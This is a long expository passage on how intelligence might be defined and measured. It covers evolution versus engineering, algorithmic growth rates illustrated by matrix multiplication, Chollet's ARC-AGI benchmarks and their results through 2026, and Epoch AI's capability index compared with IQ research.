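Yudkowsky contrasts how evolution and a human engineer find designs. He quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who said that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. He adds that the student doesn't do this by imagining quadrillions of experiments. Evolution has to try designs in real organisms, whereas the student can reason about whole classes of designs at once.

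Suppose a bridge involves 30 yes-or-no choices, such as whether the main beam should be thick. That makes about a billion possible designs. A builder who works purely by trial and error rules out only one design with each bridge that collapses. An engineer who calculates that a thin main beam would snap rules out half a billion designs before building anything. If one calculation can settle each choice, the engineer needs only 30. Ten more choices would make about a thousand times as many designs, so a builder who worked a thousand times faster could handle only ten more choices in the same time. The engineer would need only ten more calculations.

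Natural selection is better than this builder because it keeps partial improvements and adds to them. Engineers often lack a theory that would settle a choice, so they have to test prototypes. Yudkowsky thought that after five hundred years of science, human design was only starting to match what biology had achieved in a billion years. The real contrast is therefore less extreme than in the bridge example, but reasoning about classes of designs is still a different procedure from testing designs one by one.

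Thomas treats this as a difference in kind. He counts the information that evolution stores in DNA as knowledge, because it helps to bring about its own survival. But he doesn't count it as explanatory knowledge, which explains what we observe in terms of hidden mechanisms and lets us work out what would happen if something changed. The engineer's calculation about a beam that nobody has built is an example. Thomas's definition of intelligence requires explanatory knowledge, so by that definition evolution has no intelligence, and speeding it up wouldn't give it any. Someone who defines intelligence by results needn't accept his definition.

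### A faster machine against a better method

The theory of algorithms suggests one way to separate speed from method, by counting how many steps a method needs as problems get larger. Faster hardware divides the running time by the same constant at every problem size, but a better method can change how the time grows with size. If some fixed speed-up would let one system keep pace with another at every size, the difference between them amounts to speed. Otherwise, the difference is greater. Nobody can plot this growth for a whole mind, so the single-task example that follows is only an illustration.

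The task is to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The answer has n² entries, and the school method uses n multiplications for each, or n³ in total. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 grid of smaller ones, so the same method works on those blocks, the blocks within them, and so on. Each doubling of n then multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as about n^2.807. For n = 1,024, the school method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's takes about 282 million.

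Later methods reduced the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's proof of October 2026 lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. In November the company published a proof that no method can do better. The proof-checking program Lean has verified this second proof for methods that don't use division. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, even without counting additions and subtractions.

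Pass's proof shows where the saving comes from. It is based on multiplying polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². To multiply each of c + 1 polynomials by the same polynomial A, Pass subtracts a shifted copy of each polynomial from the one before it, which leaves c combinations, and multiplies each of these by A. Shifting and adding the c products cancels everything except the two ends. This gives the first answer, and the others follow from it one at a time. The sum also has a gap between its two ends, which Pass uses to carry part of one more product.

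As a result, c multiplications give c + 2 outputs. The number of outputs per multiplication rises by a fraction 2/c, while the polynomials become longer by a fraction of about 3/c. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and turns it into a method for matrices, which can reach any exponent above

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\!\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\!\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, already slightly below the previous record. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the whole expression approaches 9/4.

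Ignoring constant factors, the school method takes n³/n^2.25 = n^0.75 times as many steps as the better method. When n is 10,000, that is exactly 1,000 times as many. The table gives running times in units of one step on the slower machine.

| n | School method, slow machine | School method, machine 1,000 times faster | n^2.25 method, slow machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 1,000 | About 32,000 |
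| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million | About 5.6 million |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 100,000 | 1,000 trillion | 1 trillion | About 180 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million trillion | 1,000 trillion | About 32 trillion |

The faster machine finishes first below n = 10,000, and the better method does above it. A machine a million times faster would only move the crossing point to n = 100 million. This partly answers Hutter's difficulty about efficient programs. Removing a redundant loop may save the same fraction of the time at every size, just as a faster chip would. Strassen's method saves a larger fraction as the matrix grows, which a faster chip cannot do.

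### Constant factors in practice

The table assumes that the better method takes exactly n^2.25 steps. If it took a million times as many, it would be faster than the school method on the same machine only for n above 100 million. If the school method ran on the thousandfold faster machine, n would have to exceed 1 trillion, where each matrix has more than 10²⁴ entries.

The real constants are huge, and Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", a term for methods that outperform others only on inputs too large for anyone to ever use. OpenAI's October proof doesn't construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the company's mathematical results, quotes it as giving "no competitive finite matrix size".

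Strassen's method is useful in practice, but only for much larger matrices than a count of operations suggests. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) calculates that, for n × n matrices, it needs fewer operations than the school method from n = 16. But the earlier versions it reviews, for ordinary processors and graphics chips, became faster only from sizes between about n = 900 and n = 20,000, partly because the method moves more data in and out of memory. In the implementation tested by *A new metric for evaluating the performance and complexity of computer programs* (2025), it became faster at about 25 million entries, or n = 5,000. Even with no overhead, Strassen's method would be only about six times faster at n = 10,000.

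A machine that runs the school method a thousand times faster is therefore the better choice for any matrix that people multiply in practice. A score based on realistic tasks would rank it above a slow machine running the galactic algorithm, even though the galactic algorithm's running time grows more slowly with matrix size.

### A steeper difference of degree

A better growth rate is arguably a difference in kind, because no fixed speed-up can make up for it at every problem size. It also doesn't depend on the chip, since changing the chip alters the constant factor but not the exponent.

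But exponents can differ by tiny amounts. A recent improvement in matrix multiplication lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. No fixed speed-up can make up for that difference at every size, but the difference would equal a thousandfold speed-up only if n, the width of the matrices, had more than 18,000 digits. The phrase "difference in kind" means very little if it covers this case, so differences between exponents are better described as steeper differences of degree.

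It is more plausible to draw the line between polynomial growth, such as n³, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses this distinction against Block's table of conversations, whose size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A thousandfold speed-up lets a method that takes n³ steps handle problems ten times as large, and lets one that takes n^2.25 steps handle problems about 22 times as large. For a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, the same speed-up adds only about 10 to n, so it does little for the bridge builder who tries every design.

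Even this distinction depends on problems that can grow without limit. If problems have a maximum size, a fast enough machine can make up for any difference in growth rate. Every problem a person meets in a lifetime is limited in this way. For such problems, growth rates show how much extra speed a worse method would need. If no possible computer could provide that much speed, speed can't replace the better method in practice, although the difference is still one of degree.

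Some tasks also have a ceiling. No mind, however intelligent, can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. Two minds whose methods both reach that exponent can still differ in their constant factors, but a faster machine can make up the difference. This resembles Hutter's case of perfect players who differ only in speed. The ceiling for matrix multiplication has a proof, whereas the ceiling for all thinking in the argument about eight modes rests on a list. Such proofs are hard to find. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the complexity researcher Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the value 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2.

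Extra speed can also lead to better methods. Mathematicians took 57 years to get from Strassen's seven multiplications to the exponent 9/4. Running a thousand times faster, they could have done the same thinking in three weeks. The sped-up copy starts with the same methods as the original, but if it can learn, within a few weeks it could discover others that the original would need decades to find.

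## ARC-AGI: intelligence as the efficiency of learning

The sped-up copy could replace its methods with better ones because it could learn. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by this ability alone. He measures how much new skill a system gains relative to the knowledge it starts with and the experience it uses, and he gives no credit for skill it already has. His ARC-AGI tests apply this definition using puzzles that the test-taker hasn't seen before. The leading AI models scored below 1 per cent on the latest version when it came out in March 2026. By September one model was solving nearly all of it, usually in fewer moves than a typical person. But the score doesn't count the computation that a model uses between moves, so it leaves part of the dispute over resource use unsettled.

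### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge of the task or by training the system on a huge number of examples. With enough of either, even a system that can't handle anything new will perform very well. Block's table of conversations is an extreme case, since all its skill comes from built-in knowledge.

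People overlook this because skill is good evidence of intelligence in other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using an ability that would have worked for many other subjects. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers, in which case Chollet attributes the intelligence to them. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

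Chollet therefore separates a learner from the programs it produces for particular tasks, and his score applies only to the learner. For example, AlphaZero's training procedure is a learner, and the finished network that plays chess is a program it produced.

### The formula and two card players

Chollet's formula gives a learner's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\,\right]$$

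The average runs over the tasks T. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as a solution, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the learner to θ, so a learner that often fails gets a lower score.

All three terms in the fraction use Kolmogorov complexity. Each compares an amount of information with the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

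Priors (P) are the share of that program's information that the learner has before training. Only relevant information counts, so knowing an encyclopaedia adds almost nothing to P if the task is a newly invented card game.

Experience (E) is the total relevant information that training offers the learner, counting at each step only what the learner still lacks. Repeating a lesson adds nothing to E for a learner that absorbed it the first time, but for a slower learner it adds whatever that learner missed.

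Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that is still missing once one has the learner's initial state and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Chollet describes it in words as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained. In one of his examples, a program has to label points on a line. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and the right label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards agents for preferring simple hypotheses, whereas Chollet gives extra credit for tasks where the simplest behaviour that worked in the past isn't enough.

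Suppose the shortest program for playing a new card game well is 1,000 bits long, and the tester sets ω and θ to 1. Anna and Ben each know 200 of those bits from other games. The simplest strategy that would have worked in training supplies another 200, so 600 are still missing and GD is 0.6. One lesson contains all 800 bits they lack. Anna absorbs it all at once, so her experience is 800/1,000 = 0.8. Ben can take in only 300 bits at a time. The lesson contains 800 bits that are new to him the first time, 500 the second and 200 the third, so his experience is 1,500/1,000 = 1.5. Anna and Ben then play equally well, and so does a program whose developers built in 950 of the bits and left it 50 to learn.

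| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6/1.0 = 0.60 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6/1.7 = 0.35 |
| Program | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05/1.0 = 0.05 |

Anna scores higher than Ben because she needed less experience. She and the program have the same total of priors and experience, since each ended up with the whole solution and wasted nothing. Their scores differ only because generalisation difficulty is much lower for the program, which had almost nothing left to work out.

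The formula shares some problems with universal intelligence. Nobody can compute it, and someone has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet openly chooses tasks that matter to people. The choice of reference machine usually matters less than it does for universal intelligence, because adding 20 bits to a 1,000-bit program hardly changes these ratios. But a contrived machine could still have the solution to the card game built in.

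Chollet wants a definition that guides research, which is close to what Carnap called fruitfulness, and he doesn't claim that his is the only correct one. His definition leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, though he suggests that others could add them. Anna would get the same score however long she thought about her single lesson.

### Grid puzzles, 2019 to 2026

A practical test can't measure how much relevant information a person or a trained network starts with, but its designer can try to require only knowledge that everyone has. Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, relies on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth and share with other primates. This includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small numbers can be added, and that shapes have insides and outsides.

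Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. If all test-takers have the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, the percentage of puzzles they solve can stand in for how efficiently they learn.

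People took about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, but programs did badly on the test for years. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Ordinary language models also did badly, however much text their developers trained them on.

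In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent at about $20 per puzzle. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 per cent. The model and the examples were the same both times, so the extra computation let o3 get more skill from the same priors and experience. By Chollet's formula, this made it more intelligent, but its score per unit of computation fell by more than 99 per cent.

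The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Its puzzles need longer chains of reasoning, and people took about five minutes on each. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent at 20 cents per puzzle. By July 2026, the model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90 per cent on both versions at negligible cost, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and the winner reached 91.25 per cent.

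Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Its score per dollar is roughly 3,000 times that of the 2025 winner, although the winner solved a much larger share of a private set. When Case and Danger combined their system with the winner's neural network, the combination scored 31.53 per cent, higher than either alone, so the two methods must succeed on partly different puzzles.

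High scores on the grid puzzles may also come from heavy training on similar puzzles. The foundation keeps the official test puzzles private, but a developer can have a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* says this has probably happened, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC uses, although nobody had mentioned ARC or told it which number stood for which colour. It must have seen a good deal of ARC data, though this doesn't show how much that data raised its score.

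### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the actions do or how to win, and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The older puzzles came with examples, but here the player has to decide what to find out, as in the environments that Legg and Veness used.

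The designers tried to prevent players from winning by luck or familiarity. They wanted random play to win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, although they allowed it to win more often in the easy first levels. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They also had a test of novelty that resembles Kolmogorov complexity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs put together.

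Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The foundation chose this split because of its experience with ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for each private one.

### Scoring by actions

The score for each level compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline:

$$S = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{player's actions}}\right)^2$$

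If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. The designers square the ratio to penalise blind trial and error. They also cap the credit for beating the baseline, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15.

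This rule can rank a weaker player above a stronger one. Suppose one model matches the human baseline on the first three of five levels but never finishes the fourth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40 per cent. Another model finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, so it scores 25 per cent. A test that counted finished games would rank them the other way round. The same problem arose with the supercomputer and the phone, although here a model gets no credit for levels it can't finish.

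*ARC-AGI-3* lists several resources that an intelligent system might save, including data, time, computation and risk. It makes what it calls the "opinionated decision" to use the number of actions as a single measure of all of them. One reason is that a player who needs few actions can't be trying everything. Each action also gives the player more data and may expose it to danger, so fewer actions mean less data and less risk. Researchers can also count actions for both people and machines, but they have no good way to compare a person's thinking with a computer's.

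The argument works for data and risk, but not for time or computation. The game doesn't advance until the player moves, and reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. As with universal intelligence, a sped-up copy of a person would therefore get the same score as the original.

### Human players

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and tested 414 candidate games on them. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two finished it.

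This is why the foundation can say that humans solve 100 per cent of the games. That figure doesn't mean that an average person would solve them all. Developers also revised or dropped games that people found too hard, so the collection favours human players by design. That suits the foundation's aim of finding things that people can do and AI can't, but it makes the test a poor guide to whether people or AI learn better in general.

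The human baseline also depends on which player is used to set it. At launch it was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An April version of the paper uses roughly the median player among those who finished the level. The published score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was 0.25 per cent at launch and 0.50 per cent in the April paper. Both scores are far below the human level, but the choice of baseline could affect the outcome of a close contest.

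### From below 1 per cent to 100 per cent

The best model at the time of the April paper was Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent. In May, the foundation analysed 160 games played by two newer models, which still scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how these models sometimes mistook an unfamiliar game for a famous one such as Tetris or Breakout, so knowledge of the wrong game can make learning less efficient.

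Scores then rose quickly. The foundation's standard set-up lets a model carry written notes from one move to the next. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long.

| Model | When reported | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Not reported |
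| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The adapter exists because of a dispute about what counts as the agent. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, since the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. It found that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With reasoning preserved and old history summarised, the model scored 38.3 per cent. The official score was 7.8 per cent, but OpenAI says its score tripled, so it was probably comparing against a higher figure.

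Chollet replied that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still ruled out software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. The foundation had seen one such program, written around Opus 4.6 by researchers at Duke University, raise the model's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without the program. The researchers had in effect given the model skill at certain games by supplying their own knowledge.

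Preserving a model's reasoning doesn't give it knowledge of the games. A human player also remembers why they made the last move, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard set-up is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads in that set-up.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The model often turned an unfamiliar game into a short list of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. This is closer to Yudkowsky's engineer, who rules out whole classes of designs, than to evolution. The score partly reflects this difference, because a player that tried moves blindly would use too many to score well. But it can't show whether a model found a plan by insight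 or by checking millions of possibilities in its reasoning.

As with AlphaZero and Stockfish, the ranking of Astra and people depends on which resource is counted. Astra was more efficient than people in actions but less efficient in money. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human testers received between $115 and $140 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so each attempt cost no more than about $21.

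### Learning curves and prior knowledge

Chen objects that a learner doesn't have a single efficiency. Someone learning the piano may improve a great deal in their first ten hours of practice and hardly at all in ten hours years later, but we wouldn't conclude that they had become less intelligent. Efficiency also depends on what a person already knows. An Italian will usually learn Spanish faster than a Korean, without being more intelligent.

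Chollet's formula avoids part of this objection. It measures all the experience needed to reach a fixed level of skill, so it doesn't compare early hours with late ones. But the ranking of two learners can still depend on the level chosen, as with Hanson's crossing curves, except that the resource here is experience instead of computation. Suppose one learner reaches 80 per cent accuracy after 10 games and 95 per cent after 100, while another needs 20 and 50. If they have the same priors and each game gives them the same amount of new information, the first is more intelligent when the level is set at 80 per cent, and the second when it is set at 95.

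The formula also counts the Italian's knowledge as a prior, so she gets no credit for learning Spanish with little practice. The tests can't make the same correction. They exclude language and familiar symbols, but an adult may have spent years playing video games, and a language model has read about thousands of them. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't adjust for this knowledge. A model that needs half as many actions as a person may learn more efficiently, or it may start with more relevant knowledge.

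### A knack for puzzles

ARC-AGI may also measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Its games all take place on small coloured grids, follow fixed rules and have a definite way to win. A system could excel at them and still be slow to learn a language, a trade or a new science.

Claude Opus 5's results give some support to this worry. It scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, up from 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. But it improved much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic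 used.

The foundation replies that its private games differ from the public ones, and that its official leaderboard excludes systems built for the test. But it can't see everything that a company trained a model on. The foundation also accepts that the test is narrow. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports the foundation's view that a near-perfect score in these closed environments doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

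Even a test with no such bias would measure only learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. An experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease at once may learn nothing new, yet many people would call the diagnosis intelligent. Chollet can answer that the diagnosis is the product of earlier learning. That explains where the skill came from, but his use of the word "intelligence" is still narrower than the ordinary one.

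### When thinking is free

Reasoning between moves doesn't lower a model's score, so a model can use more computation to take fewer actions. It might compare a million ways of playing a level and then carry out the best one. *ARC-AGI-3* calls a system less intelligent if it blindly tries many options, but the benchmark's score penalises only the options that the system tries in the game.

The foundation partly makes up for this by showing cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each model's score against what it cost to run, and calls the relation between them a key measure of efficiency. The plot resembles the curves Hanson proposed, and it avoids the trouble with dividing score by cost. But price is a rough substitute for computation, since it also depends on chips, discounts and profit margins.

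More reasoning can reduce the total cost of running a model. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent for $48,090 at its medium level of reasoning and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at the maximum. It needed fewer actions on these games at the maximum level, so the foundation called the model fewer times.

### A conversion ratio with an upper bound

In 2019 Chollet described intelligence as a kind of "conversion rate" between information about some situations and the ability to perform well in many others. He has since said that this rate has an upper bound. On this view, a learner can get better at using information only until it wastes none.

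The formula suggests why there might be such a bound. A learner that ends up with the whole solution must have got all the information in it from its priors and experience, so these add up to at least 1. Generalisation difficulty can't exceed 1, so the fraction can't either. With her priors and that lesson, Anna's score of 0.6 is already the highest possible. The argument is informal, because a learner might succeed with a program other than the shortest one.

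An upper bound on efficiency does not limit what a mind can do. Two learners that waste no information could still differ enormously in speed, memory and the amount of experience they can collect, and the one with more of these would do better on many tasks. If people were already close to the bound, any mind far more capable than ours would get its advantage from these resources or from what it already knew.

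The ARC-AGI-3 results don't suggest that people already learn about as efficiently as possible. GPT-6 Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions than people on average, so the human players must have taken many actions that a better player could have avoided. Some of that gap may come from what the model already knew about games, and the number of actions is only a rough measure of experience. But anyone who thinks people are close to the limit has to explain why they needed about twice as many actions.

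## Capability indices: one score from many benchmarks

A model may do well on ARC-AGI because it is good at one kind of puzzle. One remedy is to combine its results on many different benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best model scored 174 in November 2026. Such an index is a fair guide to how a model will do on tasks like those in the benchmarks. But a single number can't show which easy tasks a model gets wrong, how it works or what it costs to run. A rival proposal from the same month would measure capability by how well a model predicts text, and it ranks some models in a different order.

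### Linking models that took different tests

A plain average of benchmark scores is misleading because different models are tested on different benchmarks. Developers seldom run old benchmarks on new models because the scores would be nearly perfect. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks, whose relative difficulty is calculated from the results of models tested on more than one. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams.

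*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A benchmark also has a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The second model takes both benchmarks, and the other two models take one each.

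| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | Not taken | 130 |
| Second | 88% | 27% | 140 |
| Third | Not taken | 50% | 150 |

The second model's score of 88 per cent on the easy benchmark puts its capability 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty under the formula, and its 27 per cent on the hard benchmark puts it 10 points below. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, the models have the capabilities shown in the last column. The third model is 20 points ahead of the first, although the two share no test and the first has the higher raw score. Under the same formula, the third model would score 95 per cent on the easy benchmark and the first would score 12 per cent on the hard one.

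Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and allows for noise in the results. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to qualify, since a score close to 0 or 100 gives little information about how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

A benchmark's slope affects how much its results count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. In this statistical model, the information in a result grows with the square of the slope, so if the two benchmarks were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI result would count about seven times as much as a WeirdML result for a model near that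 difficulty.

Epoch chooses the benchmarks, but the data largely determine their weights. Universal intelligence weights environments by their simplicity, whereas Epoch's index weights benchmarks by how sharply they separate the models being compared. A benchmark that all the leading models have solved therefore hardly affects their order, however much its tasks matter to people.

### A lead of five points

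Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

The absolute values of these scores are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, but could equally have chosen 30 and 50, so a model at 174 is not 16 per cent more capable than GPT-5. Differences between scores are meaningful, but how much a five-point difference changes a model's result on a benchmark depends on the benchmark. The third row of this table is an invented benchmark that is harder than the other two.

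| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Expected score at 169 | Expected score at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 87% | 91% |
| Invented benchmark | 170 | 0.21 | 45% | 70% |

Small gaps can also be noise. Epoch AI scores Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (90 per cent interval 142.6 to 147.3) and o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The intervals overlap, so the order of these two models is uncertain.

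Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. One could stretch the top of the scale and bend the curve to match without changing any predicted score or the ranking of models, but steps that were equal before would no longer be equal.

That matters for claims about the speed of progress. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The ratio between these rates would be different on a stretched scale. Epoch AI has some independent support for the speed-up from the evaluator METR, which estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. Growth in the index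 sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, but growth in time horizons sped up by only 40 per cent, in October of that year.

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch offers this comparison only for the time of the launch, but if it had continued to hold, the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would mean a time horizon about 28 times as long.

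### What correlated tests show about people

Epoch compares its index to an IQ test, because both are meant to capture a broad ability that is useful for many tasks. The case for such an ability in people goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and even to be better at telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests.

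Spearman explained this with a general factor, now called g, that contributes to performance on every test, alongside abilities specific to each. If one test correlates with g at 0.8 and another at 0.7, and nothing else connects them, they should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Factor analysis starts with a table of such correlations and finds the hidden factor that best reproduces them. In large sets of tests, g typically accounts for a little under half of the differences in people's scores.

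The correlations are well established, but a single underlying ability is only one explanation of them. Godfrey Thomson offered another in 1916. If there are 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 60 of them, any two tests will share about 36, which gives a correlation of about 36/60 = 0.6. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though no general ability exists.

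Correlations also depend on who takes the tests. Vocabulary and running speed correlate among children aged 5 to 15 because both improve with age, but the correlation would mostly disappear if all the children were ten.

AI models resemble the mixed-age group because newer models are better at most things. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released in the same year, and each has a variance of 1 within that year. If each skill's average rises by 2 each year for four years, the yearly averages have a variance of 5, and the skills correlate at 5/(5 + 1) = 0.83 over the whole period. One could describe what the skills share as general capability or simply as the effect of release date.

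### Looking for a common factor in AI models

Studies of language models find strong general factors. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, language and mathematics. Scores on all the tests were positively correlated, and there was a clear general factor, on which larger models scored higher. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has been taught.

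In a 2023 analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found that three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Epoch's staff have also found a second pattern in benchmark scores, which they nicknamed "Claudiness" because Claude models were typical of it. Those models were better as agents and worse at vision and mathematics than their general level would suggest.

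The index can't settle the question, because it assumes a single capability. Its slopes can only be positive, so it can't represent a benchmark on which generally stronger models do worse. Such a benchmark would get a slope near zero and so almost no weight. That is sensible if the benchmark is badly made, but if it measures a separate ability, the index hides that ability.

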